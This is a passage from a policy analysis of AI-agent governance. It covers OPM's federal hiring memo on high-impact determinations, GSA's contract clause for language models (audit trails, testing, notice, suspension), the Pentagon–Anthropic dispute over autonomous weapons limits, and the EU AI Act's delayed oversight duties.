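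This is the most generous part of the memorandum. If the plan awards five points for a professional certificate, an official can confirm the score in seconds. But if it awards up to twenty for explaining complex findings clearly, the agent has made the judgment, and an official who checks how the score was derived is mostly reading the agent's explanation of it. In a ranking, each place also depends on everyone else's score, so careful review of the top 15 would not reveal that the applicant in 16th place belonged among them. The EU's Court of Justice has taken a stricter view, treating a credit score as a decision in itself where the lender relies heavily on it.

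### The rest of OPM's table

OPM applies the same reasoning to work before and after the screening of applicants.

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | The responsible official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Drafting job analyses, crediting plans and interview questions | Officials also validate the draft against the actual duties of the job before use | Nobody performs and documents the validation |
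| Checking the file before a final job offer | The AI only points out missing papers or possible errors for staff to follow up | The output influences the candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
| Analysing completed hiring | The results describe overall patterns | Staff reuse the results in a decision about an identifiable person, which needs its own assessment |

Agencies already use AI for some of the drafting. A General Services Administration official has said that it helps staff develop job classifications quickly, according to Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026). Drafting happens before anyone applies, but a needless requirement in an AI-written crediting plan would count against every applicant who lacked it, so OPM requires validation before anyone uses the plan.

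For the check before a job offer, OPM requires staff to verify against source documents any flag that would remove a candidate. Staff also may not treat the absence of a flag as a substitute for a certification that an official must give, so an agent cannot approve a hire by finding nothing wrong with the file.

### What the agency saves

If the agency finds that the résumé agent is not high-impact, it does not have to follow the minimum practices or answer OMB's risk management questions in the annual inventory. One of those practices is training the people who use the agent. Dropping that requirement is odd, because the finding relies on the judgment of those people, who would no longer have to learn what the agent tends to miss.

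The agency must still verify, before deployment and periodically afterwards, that AI-assisted ranking correctly applies veterans' preference, the legal advantage that former service members have in federal hiring. It must also check that the process is accessible to disabled applicants, that applicant data stays in authorised tools, and that every hiring action remains documented and auditable. Applicants whom the agency finds ineligible must still be able to seek reconsideration, though OPM notes that this refers to existing procedures and creates no new right.

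OPM's model text for the written finding that goes to the Chief AI Officer has a blank for the facts of the workflow, such as the steps of independent review, and a box to tick for the conclusion. An agency must request a waiver in a separate document, which in OPM's example lists compensating controls such as human certification, audit logs and performance monitoring. The model text commits the agency to revisit its determination after a material change to the tool, criteria, workflow or context, or if audits show that the review controls are not working as documented. If the agency's logs showed that officials opened the résumé in only one case in ten, it would have to reconsider, but OPM does not specifically tell it to collect those logs.

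The choice between a human decision and an autonomous agent depends partly on the number of applications. Testing and assessing an agent costs roughly the same whether it screens 400 applications or 40,000, while the cost of independent review rises with every application. At ten minutes each, 40,000 applications would take about 6,700 hours to review, or more than three full-time staff for a year. An agency that fills a few jobs therefore has good reason to buy an agent with traceable summaries and leave the decisions to its officials. A large recruiter might do better to accept the high-impact label, apply the minimum practices and let the agent rank applicants. OPM allows this, and reminds agencies that a high-impact designation "is not a prohibition on adoption".

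An agency can also claim the exemption and let officials skim the AI's output, which takes less work than either of the other options. The dispute over the memorandum is largely about how many agencies will do that.

### A clarification or a loophole

In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, presents the memorandum as a correction to excessive caution. He writes that agencies too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blames the incentives, because a personnel officer who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. In Starr's example, AI highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, and the highlighting does not become the basis of the decision as long as the official considers the whole application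 package.

His account of the caution is plausible. Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies and found a risk-averse culture. Several who had expanded pilot projects stressed the importance of explicit permission from a supervisor. OPM's table gives personnel staff something like that permission. The effect on speed is harder to judge, because neither Starr nor the memorandum estimates how many of the 87 days AI would save.

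Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also sees the guidance as generally positive because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objects that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still escape the safeguards, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). He called OPM's treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example", since an AI summary or recommendation will probably strongly influence who gets the job. He accepts agencies' use of such tools, provided they apply the minimum practices.

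Critics had seen the same reasoning elsewhere in government before OPM wrote its memorandum. Sorelle Friedler, the former Biden administration adviser, told FedScoop in April that the words "principal basis" could confuse some officials and serve as a loophole for others. One office in the Department of Health and Human Services uses an agentic system from Palantir to extract information about the parents of children separated from their families. The department listed the system as safety-impacting in 2024 but decided in 2025 that it was not high-impact because it only extracts data and its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The department also plans to have generative AI review scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring", and did not list that use even as presumed high-impact.

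Anex-Ries noted that the department's justifications were only two sentences long and asked whether this was "an opportunistic reading of the definition". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that agencies do not publish their full analyses, so outsiders cannot check them. Neither man showed that the department had misclassified a particular system, which would take more information than the two-sentence justifications provide.

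OPM's text is stricter than much of this criticism implies. An agency could not satisfy it just by stating that the AI only extracts data, because the test also covers what the official did with the result. An agency that relied on the memorandum while its staff approved the agent's proposals without reviewing them would be violating it. Such violations are hard to detect because the test depends on how officials work, and a signed reason in the file is weak proof of independence given the evidence that reviewers tend to defer to AI. The Chief AI Officer can overrule a determination, and OPM plans to address AI when it oversees agencies' use of their delegated authority to examine applicants. Those audits could make the test effective if they compare the logs with the reasons on file, but OPM has not committed to doing so.

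Within days, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that the government was about to let AI agents interview applicants to the Tech Force, a programme that recruits private-sector technologists for two-year posts. The agents, on a platform called CodeSignal, ask standardised questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers to evaluate. OPM's table has no row for AI interviews. By its logic, the interviews would generally not be high-impact if managers went through the recordings or transcripts and gave their own reasons, but would be if managers chose from the summaries. CBS News describes the project as a pilot, so it might also qualify for M-25-21's pilot exemption if it meets conditions such as letting applicants opt out of the AI interview where possible.

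## The contract clause for language models sold to US agencies

An agency's claim against the vendor of its AI agent has to come from the contract, because neither M-25-21 nor OPM's hiring memorandum provides one. During 2026 GSA drafted a standard clause, 552.239-7001, for contracts involving large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind most current agents. The clause is mainly about protecting government data, but it also has a paragraph on human oversight, and its terms on testing, notice and suspension affect what an agency can do when an AI agent goes wrong.

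### What OMB tells agencies to ask for

M-25-22, OMB's acquisition memorandum of April 2025, directs agencies to include AI contract terms that let them test and monitor the system while they use it. For planned high-impact uses, the terms must also help agencies carry out the minimum practices, so the vendor has to supply information that the agency cannot get on its own. OMB leaves the wording to each agency. The law firm Bradley (2026) sees GSA's clause as a sign of where federal AI procurement is heading, because M-25-22 directs all agencies to impose similar requirements.

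M-26-04, which OMB issued in December 2025, applies only to LLMs. Agencies must obtain enough information from vendors to judge whether a model follows the two "unbiased AI principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*, a notice on DataBreaches.Net. The basic requirements are an acceptable use policy, a model or system card (the developer's summary of how it tested the model and where the model falls short), guidance for users and a channel for their feedback. A clerk can learn from these documents what a model tends to get wrong. But they describe the model in general, and an agent's risk also depends on the databases and payment systems that the agency connects to it.

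GSA's first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further on documentation. It would have required contractors to provide, on request, documents on the system's decision-making processes, logic and operating parameters, its known limitations, and anything else the agency needed for an impact assessment under M-25-21. The duty covered "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never tested its agent on benefit claims could probably have said it had nothing to send. The June revision added protections for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

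### From a March draft to a class deviation

GSA released the first draft on 6 March 2026 with a planned update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Industry objected to the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign AI components and the informal way GSA was making the rule. On 17 June GSA published a heavily revised version, and GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until 3 August. GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, announced on 28 September and effective on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.

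A class deviation lets an agency depart from its published procurement regulation for a whole class of contracts. GSA is using a series of them to rewrite its regulation before formal rulemaking. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's contracting staff must follow each deviation in place of the codified text until GSA rescinds it or adopts it into the regulation. They may use new language at once and must use it in solicitations issued on or after the effective date. A contracting officer may also add it to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor gets something in return.

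GSA can therefore change or withdraw the standard text more easily than it could a regulation. A vendor that has signed a contract containing the clause is still bound by it, and withdrawing the deviation later would not by itself change that contract. Agencies that buy AI outside GSA's contracts have to draft their own terms under M-25-22.

The clause changed substantially between March and October. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version. The table draws on both and on the March text.

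| Subject | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI that a contractor provides or uses in performing the contract | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or where incidental to the contract | LLMs that the government is buying, including those in document and productivity tools; generally not contractors' internal tools |
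| The contractor's suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider's compliance | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data; contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Contractor must ensure that the LLM follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the LLM prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty |
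| Suspension of use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Same | At any time |

The October clause lists "agentic systems" among the products it covers, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But GSA narrowed the clause from AI to LLMs, so it no longer covers a conventional statistical model that scores claims for fraud, even if that use is high-impact under M-25-21.

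The exclusion of internal tools may matter more for agents. Suppose an agency hires a company to process benefit applications, and the company's staff use an agent to sort them. If the agency receives only the staff's recommendations and has no access to the agent, the clause appears not to apply unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The agent could then do most of the processing, and the agency would have no right under the clause to see its steps.

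### The human-oversight paragraph

In the March draft, the contractor must give the government a means to implement "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If the system uses intermediate processing "such as reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes", it must summarise the steps between input and output. It must make the summary available in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, on the user's screen. The summary must include at least:

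- the intermediate actions and decision points
- any decision to route a task to a particular model, with the reason
- how the system retrieved data, with full source attribution, direct links and relevant excerpts

All three items concern traceability. The draft does not define "means of intervention", so a vendor could offer an approval step, a button that cancels a task or perhaps only an administrator's power to switch the agent off. Nothing in the paragraph requires the agent to wait for a person or bars it from a database.

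The trail for the disability agent in the earlier example might show that the agent read the application, found earnings of $900 in March, passed an ambiguous medical report to a larger model and approved the claim, with links to the payroll entry and the page of the report. A clerk who doubts the approval can check the evidence directly, which is much quicker than reconstructing the case. An auditor can look for patterns across thousands of trails, such as approvals in which the agent never opened the medical records.

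The trail, like the résumé summaries in federal hiring, is less useful for finding what the agent missed. An agency would therefore also want the raw log of database queries, which would show, for example, whether the agent searched for a second employer. The March draft separately requires tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of government data, and an agency could ask for the query log under that provision.

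GSA also protected the oversight paragraph from negotiation. Under the March draft, the agency and the vendor could agree, when placing an order, to change the terms on licences, privacy, data portability and notice of changes. The list of negotiable terms left out oversight, so a vendor could not have offered a lower price in exchange for dropping the audit trail.

According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft kept the requirements in substance. The government must have a means to oversee and trace the AI's processes, and the LLM must be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output in an auditable record, including for agentic processes. The draft dropped the list of negotiable terms, so any adjustment needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

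Will's account of GSA's October changes does not mention the oversight paragraph. That is some reason to think GSA left it largely alone, since vendors had complained about it and its removal would have been news, but the wording may still have changed. A vendor preparing a bid should check the paragraph in the deviation itself rather than design its audit trail from the June draft.

### What an integrator can obtain from a model developer

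Many companies that sell agents to the government build them on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these companies cannot compel a model developer to disclose intermediate steps. Pullin and colleagues describe a wider problem, which is that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know that they are supporting one.

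The objection is more serious for steps that take place inside the developer's service, where the integrator has less control. The integrator's own software usually carries out an agent's database searches, emails and payment orders, so the integrator can record them without anyone's permission. But if the developer hides the model's full reasoning, or automatically sends easy questions to a cheaper model, the integrator may be unable to report the reasoning or explain the choice of model. The March draft required summaries rather than complete reasoning, which is easier to comply with, but it also required the rationale for routing decisions.

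A GSA spokesperson answered in general terms, telling FedScoop that the agency was "thoughtfully integrating stakeholder feedback" to reduce duplicative burdens and make the clause more workable commercially. The October text does reduce the integrator's exposure when a supplier fails to comply. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and can demonstrate compliance through subcontract terms, subcontractor attestations and due diligence records. These changes do not give the integrator a way to obtain reasoning that the developer refuses to release.

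The October clause also ties suppliers' duties to the handling of government data, as Nvidia had urged. A developer that hosts the model receives the agency's prompts, so it would normally fall within the clause. An integrator could require the developer to accept the terms as a condition of the deal. A developer that publishes its model's weights for others to run may never see any government data. In that case, the integrator runs the model itself and can log far more of what the model does.

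The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the June draft's obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). GSA's later changes only partly address that complaint. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to models whose code, training data and weights are all public, but this exception does not cover models with only public weights. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the June draft, according to Will (2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

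### Testing, notice and suspension

The right to test may help an agency more than the audit trail, because testing can reveal errors that the agent does not report. The March draft let the government run automated assessments at any time, with its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and required the vendor to provide the tools. In October GSA kept the right to assess an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses.

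An agency could use this right to run 500 old disability applications with known outcomes through its agent every month. If the agent approved 98% of the valid claims in May but only 91% in June, the agency would know that something had changed, even if each refusal looked reasonable. The vendor would need to build a test mode so that the agent doesn't pay the applicants again. To measure its reviewers' accuracy as well, the agency would need to give them some of the test cases.

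The June draft did not oblige the government to disclose its benchmarks unless it cited biased AI as the reason for action against a contractor. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026) asked GSA to disclose them when it awards the contract. Vendors have a fair complaint if an agency can suspend their product over a test they have never seen. But if the agency published its 500 applications, a vendor could tune the agent to them, and the score would be weak evidence of how the agent handles new claims. The agency could publish its measures and pass marks while keeping the cases secret.

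The October clause also gives vendors seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the output less accurate or truthful. For an agent, a behavioural constraint might be an instruction not to approve a claim without a medical report. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the vendor identified the change. The notice had to explain the change's purpose, how the vendor had evaluated it and any new limitations.

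A week is long enough for the disability agent, which acts without approval, to approve about 1,400 claims at its rate of 6,000 a month. An agency that wants an earlier warning could have the agent halt automatically if it starts approving claims without the required documents.

Both drafts also provided for advance notice. In June GSA asked for at least 30 days' notice before a planned material change, including adding or replacing an LLM. In March it had also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a new major version alongside the old one for at least 30 days. Such a trial matters for human oversight because clerks learn where a particular model tends to fail. If the old model misread handwritten dates and the new one misreads tables, clerks may keep checking the dates instead of the tables.

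Agencies can suspend use in response to bad test results or a notice. Both drafts allowed suspension until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed the performance issues, which allowed disputes over whether an issue existed and whether the vendor had fixed it. The October clause allows suspension "at any time". An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices could therefore switch off its agent without first proving that the vendor's product was defective.

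The right to suspend applies to the LLM as a whole, and it is little use without staff to take over. If the disability agency has reassigned the people who used to decide the 6,000 clearest claims, suspending the agent will leave those applicants waiting. The agency may also have to keep paying during a suspension, though federal contracts normally allow the government to terminate for its own convenience. If the agency terminates for cause, the October clause caps the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on an order worth $2 million.

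### The licence for "any lawful Government purpose"

The March draft would also have widened what agencies could do with an agent after buying it. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but did not require the vendor to retrain the model.

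Some vendor policies require human oversight. For example, a vendor's terms might allow customers to use its model for benefits decisions only if a person reviews every refusal. GSA's draft took precedence over conflicting commercial terms, so an agency could have argued that it could send refusals without review unless a law required review. Likewise, an agency that had bought an agent to find missing documents could have used it for fraud investigations, although M-25-21 would still have required an assessment if the new use was high-impact.

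GSA removed both provisions in June. The June licence covers only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. PSC welcomed the narrower licence. The wording of the March licence resembles the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" in its dispute with Anthropic, but the GSA clause also concerns civilian purchasing.

The narrower licence is the closest the June draft comes to limiting an agent's scope. Like the intended purpose in the European Commission's model clauses, it is only as narrow as the buyer writes it, and it does not replace technical limits on access.

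### Advice on privileges and approvals

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has given more direct advice on limiting agents. It is one of the Five Eyes partners behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the 2026 guidance led by Australia's ASD. The guidance advises organisations to give an agent only the privileges it needs for its task and to require human approval for high-impact actions. GSA's March draft did not require either measure.

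The guidance is advisory, so vendors have no duty to follow it, and a federal agency that ignores it by giving an agent access to every database does not breach a contract or regulation for that reason alone. The guidance also leaves each organisation to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval. An agency might treat refusing a disability benefit as high-impact because the applicant loses income, and routinely granting one as safe because staff can recover an overpayment, although having to repay the money may also harm the applicant.

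An agency can make the advice binding by putting it in the order. For the disability agent, the agency could specify read-only access to medical records, no access to tax files beyond current earnings, a daily ceiling on payments and a clerk's approval before any refusal. The vendor would then have to build those limits to fulfil the contract, and the agency could use its testing rights to check that they work.

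## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department was trying to remove limits from one of its AI contracts while civilian agencies were deciding which limits to write into theirs. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, did not want the military to use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. It already had its own rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, so how much Anthropic's weapons limit would have added depends on what that directive requires. M-25-21 does not apply here, because it excludes national security systems.

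### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who sends an armed drone into an area for an hour may therefore have exercised enough judgment without approving any particular strike.

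The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A drone that destroys radar trucks is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one truck for it to strike. It is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any truck of a certain model within a ten-kilometre square, because a vehicle model is too broad to count as a "specific target group". It is still autonomous if the operator watches on a screen and can call off each strike.

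The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that is not a weapon system. That leaves out most of what Claude was doing for the department. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. ("Department of War" is the department's secondary name.)

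An AI agent that reads surveillance reports and ranks targets for an officer would probably fall outside the directive too, unless it was part of a weapon system. In that case, the weapon would normally count as semi-autonomous as long as the officer chose the targets. The officer might still defer to the agent's ranking, as immigration officers might defer to ELITE's list of addresses.

### Senior review and the ways around it

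Every weapon the directive covers needs realistic testing and a legal review. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive requires a limit on scope and something close to a stop control, but it does not require approval before each attack.

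Autonomous weapons normally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

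A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If a weapon relied on a language model, replacing the model could require a new review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by firing at equipment in a sudden or massed attack
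- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The second exemption would cover a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to stop the gun. If it had to wait for approval, the gun could fire too late, just as the hospital network tool could cut off a suspicious device too late.

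The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. Officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed any. The directive permits a fully autonomous weapon that selects human targets if it passes both reviews.

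The rule may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The department must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the memorandum provides for a classified annex, so the public may not see everything that changes. The memorandum also orders a new policy on AI in national security systems that is as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate, so some of the minimum practices could reach systems that M-25-21 excludes.

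Congress may set its own rules. The Senate's draft defence bill contains rules on autonomous weapons, while a less detailed House version would have the department consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The article described final passage of the Senate rules as uncertain.

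### From a $200 million contract to a blacklisting

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow the use of their AI for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to an Axios report cited in Kurdistan24's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Ties with Anthropic Over AI Autonomous Weapons Dispute*.

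Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to change their terms of service to allow any lawful purpose, as the Pentagon defines it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. This is weak evidence of what they signed, because a contract can permit all lawful purposes and still restrict how the military runs the model or which safeguards stay in place.

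Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday 27 February to allow it or risk losing the contract, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. The day before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The department still wanted the right to use the models for all lawful purposes.

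That evening, Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He wrote that the department had threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

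Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results, because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to consider the continued integration of Claude into its systems a security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work. These restrictions are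 narrower than the ban on working with Anthropic that Hegseth announced in February.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she read the statute as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the designation was retaliation for its speech about AI safety and that the department had given it no process beforehand. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition yet.

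Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month.

The lawsuits are about the designations and will not resolve whether the military should accept a vendor's limits. Even Amodei agreed that the department may choose contractors that suit it better.

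### Who should decide on military uses

The department argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted it as saying it would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Commanders answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, but a company's executives answer to neither.

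Limits that a vendor writes also pose a practical problem, because the vendor and the military may define terms differently. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely". The ship's gun with a sailor at the stop control is an autonomous weapon under the directive but probably not under his definition. If the two sides disagreed about a case like this during a war, a commander could hardly wait for the company's lawyers to resolve it.

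But "lawful" is a weak limit when few laws apply. As ASIS International points out, Congress has not legislated on AI in national security, and the limits on autonomous weapons are the department's own policy, which it could change. A vendor that accepts all lawful purposes also accepts whatever the next version of the directive permits, and Trump ordered a new version about three months after the dispute came to a head. Amodei made a similar point about surveillance, noting that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

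Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. Developers know a good deal about how their models fail, and it is normal for a manufacturer to refuse to sell a part for a use it considers unsafe.

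The department could answer that it runs its own tests. If Claude is as unreliable as Amodei says, a weapon that depends on it should fail the senior review, and Anthropic's limit would be redundant. That is a good answer if the reviews are rigorous, which outsiders cannot check, and nobody waives them. The reliability argument also weakens as models improve, so it supports a limit that the two sides revisit regularly better than a permanent one. It does not support the limit on surveillance, which Amodei defended by saying that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, a question on which a company has no special expertise.

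Neither limit seems to have had much practical effect at the time. The department said it did not intend either use, and Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. They disagreed about who would decide if the department's plans changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the department's refusal to accept the limits as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, because a department can reject a supplier's limits and still follow its own directive.

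Some of those who sided with neither party wanted Congress to act. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reported on a letter to congressional committees, which argued that protecting constitutional rights is Congress's job and that Americans should not have to rely on a private company for it. A statute would answer the department's objection to private control and give vendors a limit that the department could not change on its own.

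### Internal rules, vendor terms and product design

The dispute shows three places where a limit on an AI system can sit.

| Where the limit sits | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's internal rule | Directive 3000.09 | The department, which must notify Congress |
| The vendor's terms | Anthropic's two excluded uses | The vendor and the buyer, by agreement |
| The product's design | A model that declines to select targets, or a weapon with a control that halts it | Whoever controls the software |

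The department kept the first and rejected the second. Its position on design controls depends on who holds them. NSPM-11 requires military AI to be "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But it also tells national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on.

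A vendor could therefore sell the military an agent with a log, a stop button and an approval step that commanders can switch on. It could not keep a remote switch for itself, and it might need permission for an update that made the model refuse more requests. The memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many saw the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic case.

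By contrast, GSA that month dropped the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" from its draft clause for civilian purchasing. A company that sells the same agent to civilian and military buyers may need two sets of terms. It could keep a ban on unreviewed benefit refusals in its civilian contracts, if the agency agrees, but a military buyer would expect to set such limits itself.

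## The EU AI Act's oversight duties for providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts oversight duties directly on both vendors and buyers, whereas American agencies pass theirs on to vendors through contracts. A provider develops an AI system or places it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a city buys an agent to process housing benefit claims, the vendor is normally the provider and the city is the deployer.

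The Act's main oversight duties concern high-risk AI systems and do not apply yet. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who are able to do it.

### What applies now and what waits

Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

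| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits, credit scoring and recruitment |
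| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If a city's AI agent emails applicants today, its vendor must make sure the applicants know they are writing to a machine, unless that is obvious. The Act does not yet oblige anyone to supervise the agent. The AI literacy duty does apply, though the amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

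If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A recital counts systems by type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of an agent before December 2027 may go on selling identical copies without complying. Another recital equates a significant change with a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Replacing the language model behind an agent could well qualify, and vendors do that often, so agents may not stay exempt for long.

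Public authorities and their suppliers must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank has no such deadline, so it could in principle run an unchanged credit agent indefinitely.

### Which agents count as high-risk

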